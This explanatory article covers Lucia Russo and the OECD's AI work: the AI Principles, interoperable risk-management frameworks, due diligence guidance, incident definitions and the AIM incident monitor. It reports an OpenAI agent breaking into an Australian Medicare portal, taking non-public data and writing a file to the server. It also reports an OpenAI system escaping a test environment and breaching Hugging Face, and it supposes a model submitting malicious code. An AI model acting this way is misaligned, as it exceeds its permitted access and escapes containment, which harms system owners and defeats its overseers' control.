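# Lucia Russo and the OECD's work on AI incidents and risk management

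## Who Lucia Russo is and what she has done at the OECD

Lucia Russo is an economist and policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD works mainly without binding law. Its staff collect data and compare national policies, and its member governments agree on common standards. In 2019 they adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Russo is one of the officials who publicly explain the work that has followed from that standard, which covers how a company can manage AI risk under several sets of rules at once, how governments can record harm caused by AI, and how AI developers can report on their safety practices.

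Other people wrote much of the material Russo explains. OECD reports are collective work, and the OECD credits its main papers on AI incidents to her colleagues.

Russo has a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in development economics from Roma Tre University. Before joining the OECD, she was an economist in the Digital Economy and Skills Unit of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, where she designed policies on digital skills and led evaluation work on the EU's digital research programmes. According to her OECD staff profile, *Lucia Russo*, she then joined the organisation's AI unit to review countries' AI policies and analyse national strategies and regulation. At that time she was also studying for a second master's, in AI for public services, at universities in Madrid and Milan. According to a later biography, the World Policy Conference's *Lucia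 Russo*, she coordinates the country reviews and leads the development of "a composite measurement framework for AI". Neither biography lists incident monitoring or company reporting among her duties.

### The OECD AI Principles

All of this work goes back to the OECD AI Principles, which the member governments adopted in May 2019 as a formal but legally non-binding recommendation. Yoichi Iida, who chairs the OECD's digital policy committee, traced the Principles to 2016, when Japan began the discussion and proposed taking it to the OECD. He said this at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, which appears in the IGF's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI An OECD Toolkit* (2025).

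The text has two halves. The first holds five values for everyone who builds or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, build up the infrastructure AI needs, shape a suitable policy environment, prepare people for changes in skills and jobs, and cooperate across borders.

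In the recommendation, the OECD set out to write a standard "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time". Governments revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI, as the OECD noted in its five-year review. They updated the wider text in May 2024.

The OECD's papers on risk management, incidents and developer reporting mostly develop the first half, especially safety and accountability. The projects with Russo's name on them mostly concern the second half, which covers what governments do.

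### How the OECD makes a report

An OECD report on AI usually starts with the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, who write a concept note and then drafts. A group of outside experts and a working party of delegates from member governments comment on the drafts. A committee of governments then approves the text and "declassifies" it, making it public.

The OECD took a year and a half to develop and publish its paper defining an AI incident, which is about twenty pages long. The Secretariat brought a concept note to the Working Party on AI Governance in November 2022. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists six meetings of the expert group and five of the working party at which members discussed the text or earlier versions of it. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper in writing on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published it that May.

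Many of the people who shaped it were not OECD staff. The expert group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, the US standards agency NIST, the White House science office and the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre. Its members included campaigners, academics and people from IBM, GitHub and IKEA. Business and civil-society bodies attached to the OECD also sent comments.

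The 2022 working definition had two parts, one for harm to people, property or the environment and one for breaches of human rights. The definition the committee approved has four, including disruption of critical infrastructure, and draws on the EU's then-proposed AI Act.

For this reason, a named author of an OECD paper is best understood as its drafter. The drafter's choices matter, but governments have reviewed the paper's position and could have objected to it. Signed posts on the OECD's AI blog, by contrast, carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

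### Who wrote the papers on risk and incidents

The incident papers have the clearest credits. The first, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), surveys how existing laws and standards define harm, hazards and incidents. The foreword lists Karine Perset, Luis Aranda, Orsolya Dobe and Valéria Silva as the team. According to the acknowledgements, Aranda and Dobe led the drafting, with contributions from Silva and from Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation. The committee then responsible for digital policy approved the paper on 12 October 2023.

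Perset and Aranda are the only credited writers of the 2024 definitions, though they thank Paeth for initial research and drafting. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) wrote the common list of criteria that followed, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. A different body, the Global Partnership on AI, approved that paper on 13 December 2024. The partnership is an international initiative that joined forces with the OECD in July 2024.

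None of the three papers lists Russo as an author. She is also absent from their acknowledgements, which name dozens of people, including some OECD staff from outside the drafting teams. The posts on incidents in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* blog listing are credited to Perset, Aranda, Bénédicte Rispal and John Tarver.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is the OECD's study of what AI developers disclose under the G7's voluntary code of conduct. It draws on submissions from 20 organisations. The catalogue entry does not list Russo as an author.

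No public credit to Russo has turned up for the OECD's two risk-management reports of 2023. *Advancing accountability in AI* sets out a general process for managing AI risk, and *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compares existing frameworks. EconPapers, an online catalogue of economics papers, lists the OECD as the sole author of both, and the OECD's own web pages for them include no personal names. The comparison of frameworks was a group effort, since the OECD gave its expert network the job of mapping the various standards onto one another. Russo may have contributed to the reports, but there is no basis for calling them hers.

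*The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* surveys national AI strategies, the bodies that oversee them and the regulatory approaches that countries had reported by May 2023. Russo analyses national AI strategies in her job, but the OECD's web page for the paper lists no author, and her job description alone is not enough to credit her with it.

### The work she leads or presents

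Russo's clearest personal credit is for a report on the European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint programme of the European Commission and EU member states, dating from 2018, for developing and using AI. The report's acknowledgements list a team of seven "led by Lucia Russo". Three of them, Noah Oder, Sara Marchi and Chaerin Lim, were consultants to the OECD. Perset, by then acting head of the OECD's AI division, gave strategic direction and edited the text.

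The Commission was also closely involved. Nine officials from its AI Office gave guidance and comments, and the office's director and one of its unit heads were among those who provided input and review. This involvement helps with factual accuracy, but it also means that one of the plan's two owners contributed to the report about it, so the report is not an independent audit. The OECD blog later listed Russo as co-author of a post with two people from the project: Guillermo Hernández, a member of her team, and Antoine-Alexandre André, one of the Commission officials who had commented.

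Her work on individual countries is the longest-running item in her biographies. She first conducted AI country reviews and later coordinated them. In these reviews, as in the EU report, OECD staff compare what a government has promised on AI with what it is doing.

The OECD AI Policy Toolkit, proposed by Costa Rica, turns that kind of knowledge into advice. Costa Rica's representative told the 2025 Internet Governance Forum that the OECD had supplied guidance, but that many countries, especially in the Global South, lacked the tools and institutions to act on it. Russo presented the toolkit's design at the same session. A government would start with a self-assessment to identify where its AI governance needed strengthening and which priorities it might set. The toolkit would then suggest practices from countries with similar problems. Its second component would build on the national policies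 the OECD already collects in its online AI Policy Observatory.

Russo said that the OECD would develop the toolkit together with its future users. At regional workshops, officials who design AI policy would describe the obstacles they faced, the resources they lacked and the practices that had worked for them. The first would take place in Asia with Japanese support, and others would follow for Africa and for Central and South America. (The forum's record is live captioning and has errors. It puts North Korea among the toolkit's backers, where Russo must have meant South Korea. Her exact wording there deserves some caution.)

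Another speaker, Anne Rachel Inné of Niger's national agency for the information society, welcomed the idea but argued that such a toolkit can help African governments only if its guidance is modular. She added that real cases would help them more than generic benchmarks, which "don't really show you how to make it work at home".

The OECD released the toolkit in June 2026 as a way for governments to map their AI policies, identify priorities and explore examples, much as Russo had described. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the OECD plans to add more policy examples and guidance for particular sectors. Records show that Russo presented the project and, in the words of the Costa Rican speaker, "represented" the Secretariat, but not whether she also led the project.

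Her later biography says she leads the "composite measurement framework", a way to combine many indicators into one comparable picture. This is very probably the OECD.AI Index, because the OECD (2026) used the same phrase to describe the index's method when it released the technical paper on 19 February. No other OECD project considered here fits the phrase. The identification still rests on matching language, because the announcement has no named author.

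The index combines 28 indicators and covers the OECD's member countries. According to its foreword, it follows the five policy areas in which the AI Principles make recommendations to governments. A country may therefore do well because it funds research, trains workers and has a national strategy, but the index does not measure whether the AI systems in use there are fair or safe.

### Her general position

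Russo set out her broader view on 14 December 2024 at the World Policy Conference, an annual meeting on international affairs. She spoke as an official. The moderator asked her for "the OECD perspective" on productivity, and she answered with the organisation's history, its data and her colleagues' estimates. Her remarks are therefore better evidence of the OECD's position than of her private views.

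Russo began with the economics of AI, according to the transcript from the World Policy Conference (2024). She said generative AI start-ups received 18% of venture capital, up from 1% in 2022. Estimates of what AI will add to annual labour productivity growth ranged, she said, from about 0.1 percentage points, in work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 1.5. OECD economists estimated between 0.5 and 0.9. She took this to mean a real gain, but not a return to the growth rates of the 1960s. She said the outcome would depend on how capable AI systems became, how well different sectors integrated them, and whether labour and capital moved to where they were most productive. She thought adoption, meaning how many firms and people use the technology, was perhaps the most important factor.

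She therefore argued for regulation on the grounds that people will want AI systems only if they trust them to be transparent, accountable and safe. Policy frameworks can build that trust, so they support adoption as well as protection, but they "should not hamper innovation". She also asked governments to invest in digital infrastructure and above all in skills, and to make it easier for workers and capital to move across the economy. She called support for adoption "perhaps the most important" of these tasks.

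In this argument, trust is partly a means to an economic end, which is natural for an organisation that mainly works on economic policy. Russo gave figures for productivity but none for the link between trust and use. That link is plausible for a hospital or bank that is accountable for the system it buys, but less obvious for someone trying out a free chatbot. She also did not say what a government should do when a safety rule would both build trust and slow innovation.

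The risks she named were disinformation, the use of copyrighted work to train models, and job disruption. She said job disruption had not yet reached the scale people had feared. She did not mention incident reporting or AI developers' safety practices.

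## Managing AI risk under several frameworks at once

A company that sells the same AI system in several countries may have to satisfy different rules in each. Russo said at an Internet Governance Forum session in Riyadh on 17 December 2024 that these differences raise compliance costs for companies that operate across borders. The session's transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Revitalizing Trust* (2024).

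The European Union has a single law, the AI Act, for AI systems in all sectors. Canada and Brazil were debating similar bills at the time. The United Kingdom and Israel had set out general principles and left detailed rules to each sector. The United States relied mostly on technical standards and voluntary commitments, alongside an executive order that President Trump revoked a month later.

Pellerin Matis of the software company Oracle, who sat on the same panel, wanted governments to harmonise their rules. Oracle would benefit from cheaper compliance, and Russo gave no figure for the cost, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is. There is better evidence that the rules are multiplying. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a policy brief from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, describes rules that differ by jurisdiction, sector and technology.

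The OECD's answer is interoperability, which means that work done to satisfy one set of rules can count towards another, even though the two differ. The idea comes partly from data protection. Countries with different privacy laws had already looked for ways to let personal data cross borders while still protecting it, as the OECD analyst Caira (2023) explained in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*.

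Managing AI risk under several frameworks starts with comparing their vocabulary. Russo pointed out that the EU, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) and NIST in the United States had all adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD (2026) acknowledges in the glossary of its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that some of these definitions differ slightly from its own. Other terms still cause confusion. For example, to "deploy" a system means to make it available for use in the OECD AI Principles, but a "deployer" in the EU's AI Act is an organisation that uses one.

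### The four steps

The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, published in February 2023, condenses risk management into four steps. These draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 31000 (an international standard for managing risk of any kind) and the OECD's earlier guidance on due diligence, the process a company uses to find, prevent and account for harm linked to its business.

The first step is to define the scope, context and criteria. An organisation chooses which system and which phase of its life cycle to examine, and identifies who builds the system, who uses it, whom it affects and which principles apply. It should finish with a written description of the system and a standard for judging the risks.

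It then assesses those risks by identifying how the system could harm individuals, groups or society and estimating how likely and how serious each harm is. The OECD also says that small risks can combine into a larger one. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one applicant does limited damage, but if thousands of employers use the program, the same error could shut a whole group out of an occupation. This step produces a list of risks in order of importance.

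Treating a risk means stopping, preventing or reducing it, with effort proportionate to its likelihood and scope. This leads to changes in the system or in how people use it, and ideally to some evidence that the changes work.

Governing, the last of the four, continues throughout the other three. The organisation makes risk management routine, monitors and reviews the process, keeps records, and communicates with and consults the people concerned. An outsider who wanted to know why a company accepted a particular risk would look in these records.

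The organisation repeats the steps at every phase of the system's life: planning and design, data collection, model building and validation, deployment, and operation. For a hiring program, it might ask at the design stage whether software should rank applicants at all, and at the data stage whether past hiring decisions would carry old prejudices into the model. Findings from each stage inform the others, so a fault that appears in operation can lead the developer to re-examine the data. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD also tells companies to review their first survey of risks when they enter a new country, restructure, or face a significant change in the law.

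### Comparing the frameworks

*Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, published by the OECD in November 2023, uses these four steps to compare frameworks. It assigns each part of a framework to one of the steps and sets it beside the corresponding parts of other frameworks. OECD experts planned to cover documents from NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the international standards organisation ISO, the engineering association IEEE and the OECD itself.

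They found that all the frameworks they analysed follow a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process. The main correspondences look like this:

| OECD step | NIST framework | ISO 31000 | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Scope, context and criteria | Identify |
| Assess | Measure | Risk assessment | Assess and prioritise |
| Treat | Manage | Risk treatment | Cease, prevent and mitigate |
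| Govern | Govern | Communication, monitoring, recording and reporting | Embed in policies, track and communicate |

The frameworks order and group their steps differently. NIST puts governance first, as does the OECD's due diligence process, which starts with company policies. ISO 31000 treats monitoring as a separate step, while NIST makes it part of governance. In the due diligence process, companies rank risks as part of assessing them, whereas NIST puts ranking under "manage". These differences matter little to a company that repeats the whole cycle, since it will reach every step anyway.

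Differences of scope matter more. NIST and ISO 31000 define risk to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. The AI Act addresses harm to public interests and fundamental rights, and the OECD addresses harm to people, the environment and society. A company could therefore have a thorough risk assessment that is mostly about its own commercial prospects and is of little use to a European regulator. Due diligence also covers more of the supply chain than most of the other frameworks, because it includes harm caused by a company's suppliers and customers.

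The frameworks are also written for different readers. IEEE 7000 is a standard for people designing a system. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is for developers of advanced AI, so much of it has little relevance to a small firm with a simple program.

According to Caira, most of the differences between frameworks lie in governance. For example, in NIST's crosswalk, which matches its own framework clause by clause to the AI risk standard ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO clause on communication and consultation has no match. A company that followed the NIST framework in full could not assume that it had met that clause.

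The OECD's finding is credible, but the OECD had built its four steps from the NIST framework, ISO 31000 and its own due diligence guidance, so those three were bound to fit. The agreement of other frameworks is better evidence. So is a separate comparison by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which also found significant commonalities. However, that comparison used NIST's four functions to organize the frameworks, and it found that they vary in how specific they are. Some give engineers controls to apply, while others address only policy.

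Even the OECD does not always classify the same provision the same way. Its 2026 glossary pairs "assess" with NIST's "measure". But in the same document, the table for identifying and assessing harm cites NIST's "govern" and "map" functions, and "measure" appears only under tracking results. A company that relied on the table alone might start measuring too late.

### An illustration: one hiring tool, two markets

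Suppose a firm sells employers in Germany and New York software that ranks job applicants' CVs. In Germany, it must comply with the AI Act. In the United States, it follows the NIST framework voluntarily, and its customers are subject to discrimination law.

To define the scope, the firm writes down what the tool is for, which data it uses, who will operate it and whom it could harm. NIST asks for this information under its "map" function. The firm also needs it to identify known and foreseeable risks, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires. One system description can serve both purposes. The firm must separately establish whether EU law treats the tool as high-risk. In its guidance, the OECD lists CV-sorting software among the uses that leading frameworks have identified as potentially high-risk.

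Next the firm tests the tool. If it recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women, the ratio is 0.75. The firm can describe the test, the data and the result in one report and use it in both markets. Such a report can be useful under several frameworks where their provisions overlap. In another crosswalk, NIST matched the clause on risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, to several provisions of its own framework. But the report cannot settle whether a ratio of 0.75 is lawful, because German and American courts would each apply their own law.

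Suppose the firm then finds that the tool marks people down for career breaks. The firm removes that feature, runs the test again and tells customers to have a recruiter review the rejections. Its record of the changes and the second test is evidence for the AI Act's provisions on reducing risk and on testing, and for NIST's "manage" function.

The two markets differ most clearly at the last step, when the firm appoints someone to take charge of the tool, logs complaints and repeats the test at intervals. This is good practice under the NIST framework, but the AI Act makes much of it a legal duty for high-risk systems. The firm must have a quality management system, give employers information about the tool and monitor it after sale. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must also complete a formal conformity assessment before it sells the tool. Its NIST paperwork may supply evidence for that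 assessment but cannot replace it.

European paperwork is also not enough in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use an automated hiring tool, and to notify candidates. An auditor might reuse the firm's data, but the firm cannot do the audit itself.

The firm would also have to keep its comparison up to date. The OECD approved its tables of matching provisions in January 2026. According to the online *AI Governance Handbook*, the EU reshaped the AI Act that May through a package called the Digital Omnibus.

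### What Russo wanted instead of harmonisation

At another session of the 2024 forum, Russo said that full harmonisation of rules was perhaps neither achievable nor desirable, because countries differ in their values, their technology and the history of their institutions (IGF, *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework*, 2024).

Russo proposed guidance that would spare companies "yet another framework they have to comply with". A company that had met a requirement in the EU, for instance, could use it to see what this meant for compliance in the United States or elsewhere. She expected the guidance to be ready in 2025. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives 19 February as the date the OECD published it.

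According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It is voluntary for companies. It covers suppliers of data, computing power and money, the companies that build and run AI systems, and ordinary businesses that use them. For example, it covers a bank that lends to an AI developer and a retailer that buys a chatbot. It doesn't cover mining or the manufacture of hardware components, because the OECD has separate guidance for them.

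The OECD asks these companies to do six things:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what they have done.
6. Provide or help with a remedy where appropriate.

What the OECD expects a company to do depends on the company's part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and make amends. If it contributes substantially to harm by someone else, it should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the other party to change. If its only link to the harm is through a business partner, it should use its influence over that partner.

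The OECD illustrates contributing to harm with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. One customer, already fined for unlawful union-busting, uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm, the product had too few safeguards and the buyer had a known record. In a variation, a university obtains the software for a research project and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed in this case because it had no good reason to foresee the misuse.

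Responsibility can also grow over time. In another of the OECD's cases, a developer of a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers are psychologically harmed by viewing graphic images. At first the developer is only linked to this harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing about it, it may become a contributor.

This part of the guidance goes well beyond comparing frameworks, and following it would be demanding. A developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers, and those customers may have no alternative supplier. The OECD acknowledges both difficulties. It lets companies concentrate on the most serious risks, adjusts its expectations to a company's size, and treats ending a business relationship as a last resort that will sometimes be impossible.

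Early reactions to the guidance were mixed. Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), a government office whose job includes promoting the OECD's standards and guidance for multinationals, called it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *OECD publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, thought it would be useful beyond the multinationals it was written for. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that had campaigned for two years for a stronger text, was less favourable. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it considered the guidance a useful resource but was disappointed that the final version did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

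### Similar steps, different duties

The guidance only partly does what Russo had described. For each of the six steps, a table shows where related provisions appear in other frameworks. The OECD says this is "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the provisions may vary, and warns companies not to use the guidance as a blueprint for compliance. A company can therefore find out which American provision corresponds to a European one. To save much money, it would also need to know whether the work it did for the American provision is enough for the European one, and for that it still needs a lawyer.

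The overlap is also uneven. The table for the first step, on policies and management, covers 18 frameworks. The table for the last step, on remedies, covers only seven and omits the AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO standards. The OECD says that other frameworks deal less fully with remedies and with consulting the people affected. A company that has met the other rules may still have most of the work to do on these subjects.

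Thomas Schneider, vice-chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, raised a more basic objection at the session where Russo argued against full harmonisation. He asked who defines what a risk is, and who decides when it is high or too high. In Liverpool, he said, a series of fences keeps people away from the Mersey. In Basel, he said, thousands of people swim in the river among cargo ships and would disobey a government that tried to stop them. Two countries could therefore follow the same four steps and agree on the facts, but still reach opposite conclusions.

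In the transcript published by the IGF, Schneider answered the question himself, saying he expected people to accept common international rules where they have to trust experts, as in aviation or heart surgery. Where AI affects their own choices or freedom of expression, he expected them to want to decide for themselves, and said "we will have to live with some kind of diversity". Melinda Claybaugh of Meta suggested a common minimum that countries could add to. She also said that even in the EU, which already had its AI law, people did not yet agree on which uses were prohibited or high-risk.

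Russo did not reply to Schneider directly. In her closing remarks, she called for rules that governments can revise as the technology changes, with requirements based on a careful assessment of each system's impact. She had argued earlier that data on actual incidents should help determine which uses count as high-risk. Governments can use such data to see how often a kind of system causes harm, but they still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

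In its guidance, the OECD says that the criteria for high-risk uses vary by jurisdiction, gives examples from the AI Act and the Hiroshima code, and tells companies to set their own thresholds for the risks they will tolerate. It calls this approach "risk-agnostic" and says it will keep the text from going out of date. The approach also helps explain OECD Watch's complaint about the risks the guidance does not identify. A firmer list would have made it harder for companies to overlook a danger, but dozens of governments would first have had to agree on its contents.

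## Classifying, reporting and counting AI incidents

Russo wanted evidence of actual harm to help decide which uses of AI to classify as high-risk. To collect that evidence, countries have to agree on what an AI incident is and how to describe one, and someone has to count the incidents.

The OECD started with the definition of an incident. For a 2023 stocktaking, Perset and colleagues reviewed more than 30 laws, standards and other frameworks. Nearly every definition was based on harm, but some covered actual harm, some potential harm and some both. Countries also used different words for similar things, such as "anomaly" and "hazard".

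### What counts as an incident

Under the definition that followed in 2024, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
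- harm to property, communities or the environment

These headings are broader than they look. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health and financial loss under property. They put damage to a person's reputation under rights and damage to a company's under property. Misuse counts, and so can harm that occurs before a system is in wide use, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected works.

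The OECD blog post *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes two AI incidents. In one, a woman gave 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt. This was harm to property through deliberate misuse. In the other, a man spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in a state where he did not live. The software harmed him only indirectly, through the authorities' decision to act on the match.

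An incident is serious if someone dies or if the harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment is serious. Disruption to critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If a failure cut off a city's water for a week and engineers then restored the supply, the disruption would not qualify, although the incident might still be serious because of illness or damage. The most severe grade is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

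When harm is plausible but has not occurred, the event is an AI hazard, or a serious hazard if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Near misses are hazards. The OECD does not say how likely harm must be to count as "plausible", and it lets each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so two countries could use the same definitions and still report very different numbers of serious incidents.

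### Applying the definitions

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows that it can be hard to distinguish an incident from a hazard. The classification here is the author's, not the OECD's.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved public and non-public data and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

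This event narrowly qualifies as an incident because of harm to property. There is no report of injury or of a lasting disruption to Medicare, and without personal data it is hard to point to a violation of privacy. But the agent altered a government server without permission, and public employees had to investigate the breach and secure the system. The OECD counts financial harm as harm to property and sets no minimum amount. Someone who did not count the cost of the clean-up could reasonably call the event a hazard. The incident does not look serious on the known facts, though Australia could set a lower threshold for government health systems.

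A hypothetical case falls close to the line, on the other side. Suppose a model submits malicious code to a real software project while a developer is testing the model. The project's maintainer spots the code and rejects it before anyone uses it.

If the code submission harms nobody, it is a hazard, more precisely a near miss. Whether it is a serious hazard depends on what the code could have done and how many people rely on the project. But if the maintainer loses a paid day's work dealing with the submission, that is a small financial harm, and the event becomes an incident.

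### What a report should contain

The OECD's reporting framework of February 2025 is a list of 29 items for describing an AI incident. Perset and colleagues began with 88 candidates from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal on product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a separate, human-reviewed collection. Ten items made the list because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. The OECD added 19 more to cover details those ten left out.

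The items fall into eight groups. Nine items cover basic facts about the event, four cover the harm, three cover the people affected and their rights, and four cover the economic setting, such as the industry. Of the technical items, one covers training data, three cover the model and two cover the system's task and autonomy. The last three items are for the response, steps to reproduce the event and anything else.

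Only seven items are mandatory. The table applies them and some optional ones to the Medicare case. The entries are again the author's.

| Item | Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | AI agent breaches a government health statistics portal |
| Description (mandatory) | During a research task, the agent retrieved non-public data and wrote a file to the server |
| Link to the AI system (mandatory) | Direct cause |
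| Submitter (mandatory) | OpenAI as developer, or Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | OpenAI's email to the agency; documents tabled in parliament |
| Severity (mandatory) | Incident |
| Harm type (mandatory) | Economic or property |
| Date and country | 19 June 2026, Australia |
| Developer | OpenAI |
| Affected parties | Government |
| Autonomy | Probably high, with no person approving each step |
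| Action taken | OpenAI notified the agency, which investigated and secured the portal |
| Link to training data or model | Only OpenAI could say |

A report can thus be complete without a date, a country, or the name of the system or its developer. This makes the form easier to fill in for a victim who does not know which company's software was involved, but it also makes it harder to recognise when two reports describe the same event. Countries may make more of the items mandatory, and a regulator would have to do so if it wanted to compare products.

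The form also has no separate field for delay, which was a large part of the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The OECD asks when the event first occurred, but not when the developer discovered it or whom it told, so a submitter could add those details only as free text.

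### Who would file, and who uses the form

Anyone who knows about an event may file a report under the framework, including governments, campaign groups, developers, users and people who suffered harm. Developers and users of the system can say what they did to stop or reduce the harm. The OECD has defined only the contents of a report and does not require anyone to submit one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, shows how much remains to be settled. Besides deciding what to report, a government has to choose who receives the reports, whether to enforce reporting, whether to allow anonymous reports and what happens after a report is made. The OECD leaves nearly all of this to national authorities. Its own form may deter some people, such as employees reporting their own company,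 because it requires information about the submitter, including an email address and affiliation.

No government is known to require reports in this format. The OECD "encouraged" national authorities to test the framework, and its policy database lists it as active but non-binding in the entry *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. The EU's rules on serious incidents do not appear to use the 29 items either. However, the OECD modelled its definition of a serious incident on the draft AI Act, so a company might recognise the same event as serious under both the framework and the EU rules. It would still have to follow the EU's own reporting procedure.

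The OECD wanted to test the form by letting the public submit reports to its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It had announced plans for open submissions in 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still describes open submissions as under development, so AIM depends on news reports.

### How AIM turns news into records

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day, and handles them like this:

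1. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The same two models classify the individual articles. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the first step made it an incident.
3. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as harm type, severity and country. It works from three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
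4. The software finds the ten most similar records already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new record.

The process runs daily and collects articles for up to four days after an event. It is quick and covers far more news than a small staff could read. But the published method includes no step where a person checks a record, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the information. The models also write the summary when the record first appears, so a later correction or court ruling may not change it.

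The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to become a separate event. Duplicates can also arise sooner. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AIM has at least three records of this. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July, while *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) are both dated 28 July. The later two name further victims, which may be why the software classified them as new events.

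In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The first 20 records on its list were ten incidents and ten hazards. Eight of the hazards were warnings or forecasts, such as Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction and a Danish central bank statement about cyber risks. Only one of the ten hazards, a cyberattack that Greek ministries had repelled, was a clear near miss.

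Perset and Aranda include "AI-related risks" among hazards if they could lead to incidents. Almost any credible warning could fit that description, so the warnings are not simply software errors. But a count that gives an interview the same weight as a repelled attack partly measures how much people talk about AI risk. The OECD more or less acknowledges this by labelling AIM an "automated media discourse monitor".

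The incidents also need careful interpretation, since each adds one to the total despite their differences. According to AIM's summaries, three of the ten came from lawsuits whose allegations no court had yet decided. The others included a false dating rumour about two South Korean actors and a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations.

### More incidents, but a steady share

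Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives a monthly OECD count of 435 at the start of 2026, up from an average above 300 over the preceding months. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's count is about ten times as high, mainly because AIM gathers records automatically and includes so many hazards.

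The OECD's documentation for AIM gives a figure of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The monthly counts above work out at 10 to 15 a day.

At a conference in January 2026, AIM's developers reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. This happens when incidents and AI coverage grow at the same rate. If the news goes from 1,000 AI events a day to 2,000, and the incidents and hazards among them go from 10 to 20, their number doubles but their share stays at 1%. If they rise only to 16, their number is up 60% but their share falls to 0.8%. By December the OECD was saying that the share had gone down.

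The share compares news about AI incidents with other news about AI, such as product launches, investments and speeches, rather than with how much people use AI. A stable share therefore does not show that the level of safety is stable. A busy month for product launches would lower the share even if the amount of harm stayed the same. To find out whether AI was becoming safer, researchers would have to compare harm with use, as they compare road deaths with miles driven.

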